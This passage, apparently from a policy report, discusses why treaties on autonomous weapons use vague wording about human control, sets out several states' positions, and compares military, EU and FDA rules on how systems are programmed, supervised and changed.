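One good reason for vague wording is that a number suited to one weapon can be absurd for another. If a treaty gave every operator at least 30 seconds to consider an attack, a ship could not lawfully defend itself against a missile that would arrive in 20. The same rule would permit an exhausted operator to approve an attack on a crowded street after 31 seconds. The United States prefers the flexible word "appropriate" partly because of this problem.

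Technology also changes faster than treaties. In den Bosch wanted a characterisation that would last, which is harder if it names particular techniques. A treaty that had banned Lambert's genetic algorithms in 2017 would not cover the language models that now write much of the code at AI companies.

Government lawyers worry about what courts and critics might later read into a new term. Turkey stated that "must" in the report reflects duties states already have, and that accepting the word does not mean accepting new customary law. States have also joined different treaties, so the same sentence may restate one country's duties and add to another's. In den Bosch deleted one paragraph over its verb, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

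Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. The United States helped draft the eleven Guiding Principles that the expert group adopted in 2019, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* notes that the country has cited them ever since. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully and humans cannot hand responsibility for compliance to machines. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions, because autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. It regards human control as important but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

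Armies also have secrets to protect. Turkey wanted to make clear that nobody could use the report to demand source code or training data. An enemy who knew exactly what an operator must confirm before an attack could try to fake or hide it. Verification may be a bigger obstacle. Inspectors can count missile launchers in satellite images but can't see whether a rival has retrained its target-recognition software, so a government that follows a strict rule would have to trust its enemies to do the same.

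Vague wording is a problem for governments too. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the application of international law. If Russia alone decides which forms of control are enough for its weapons, a Ukrainian court has no agreed standard for showing that the control was inadequate. The same is true in reverse, so a state that wants to set the standard for its own weapons has to accept that its enemies can do the same.

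Most of the objections apply to fixed numbers and lists of banned techniques more than to a duty to follow a procedure. A treaty could require a named person to test and approve any change in how a weapon selects its targets before the weapon uses it. Such a rule would not name a technology, reveal source code or set a deadline in seconds, and the Pentagon already has a similar rule for itself. Verification would still be a problem, and a government at war might reasonably refuse to rely on an enemy's paperwork. But a military court would at least have a clear question to ask about its own side's weapons.

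### The rules and the four processes

The table shows what each rule requires of people in each process. A rule can be strict about one process and silent about another.

| Rule and status | Programming | Piloting | Supervision of piloting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert group's report, 2026 (agreed but not binding) | Legal reviews, which each state conducts under its own obligations | The machine may do it, and this ability defines the weapons covered | Requires control and human judgment, but states dispute how direct it must be | Only indirectly, through legal reviews and the need for effects that people can understand |
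| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 (binding within the Pentagon) | Realistic testing, and approval by senior officials for most new weapons | The machine may do it within set limits | Clear controls for operators, but no override for every weapon | New tests after changes, and new approval after substantial ones |
| French defence ethics committee, 2021 (advice) | The machine must not change its rules beyond set limits | The machine may do it within a commander's limits | A commander must assess the situation | Acceptable only within the limits people have set |
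| China's five characteristics, 2018 and 2022 (negotiating position) | No separate requirement | Objects to a complete absence of human control | Objects if nobody can stop the weapon | Objects to evolution beyond human expectations, perhaps only together with the other four |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law, but duties postponed; excludes weapons) | Risk management, documentation and assessment | The machine may do it | Competent overseers who can override and stop the system | Data rules, control of feedback loops, and limits on later changes |
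| FDA change control plans (in use for medical devices) | Approval of planned software changes | The machine may do it if the device's authorisation allows it | Left to other rules for the device | Approval of the changes, the tests and the limits in advance |
| Manchester Compact, 2026 (proposal) | Independent checks might cover it | Not specified | "Human oversight", not yet defined | Independent checks might cover it |
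| US and Chinese statements, November 2026 (political promises) | Not specified | Humans "involved" in military decisions, by the American account | "Human control", not defined | Not specified |
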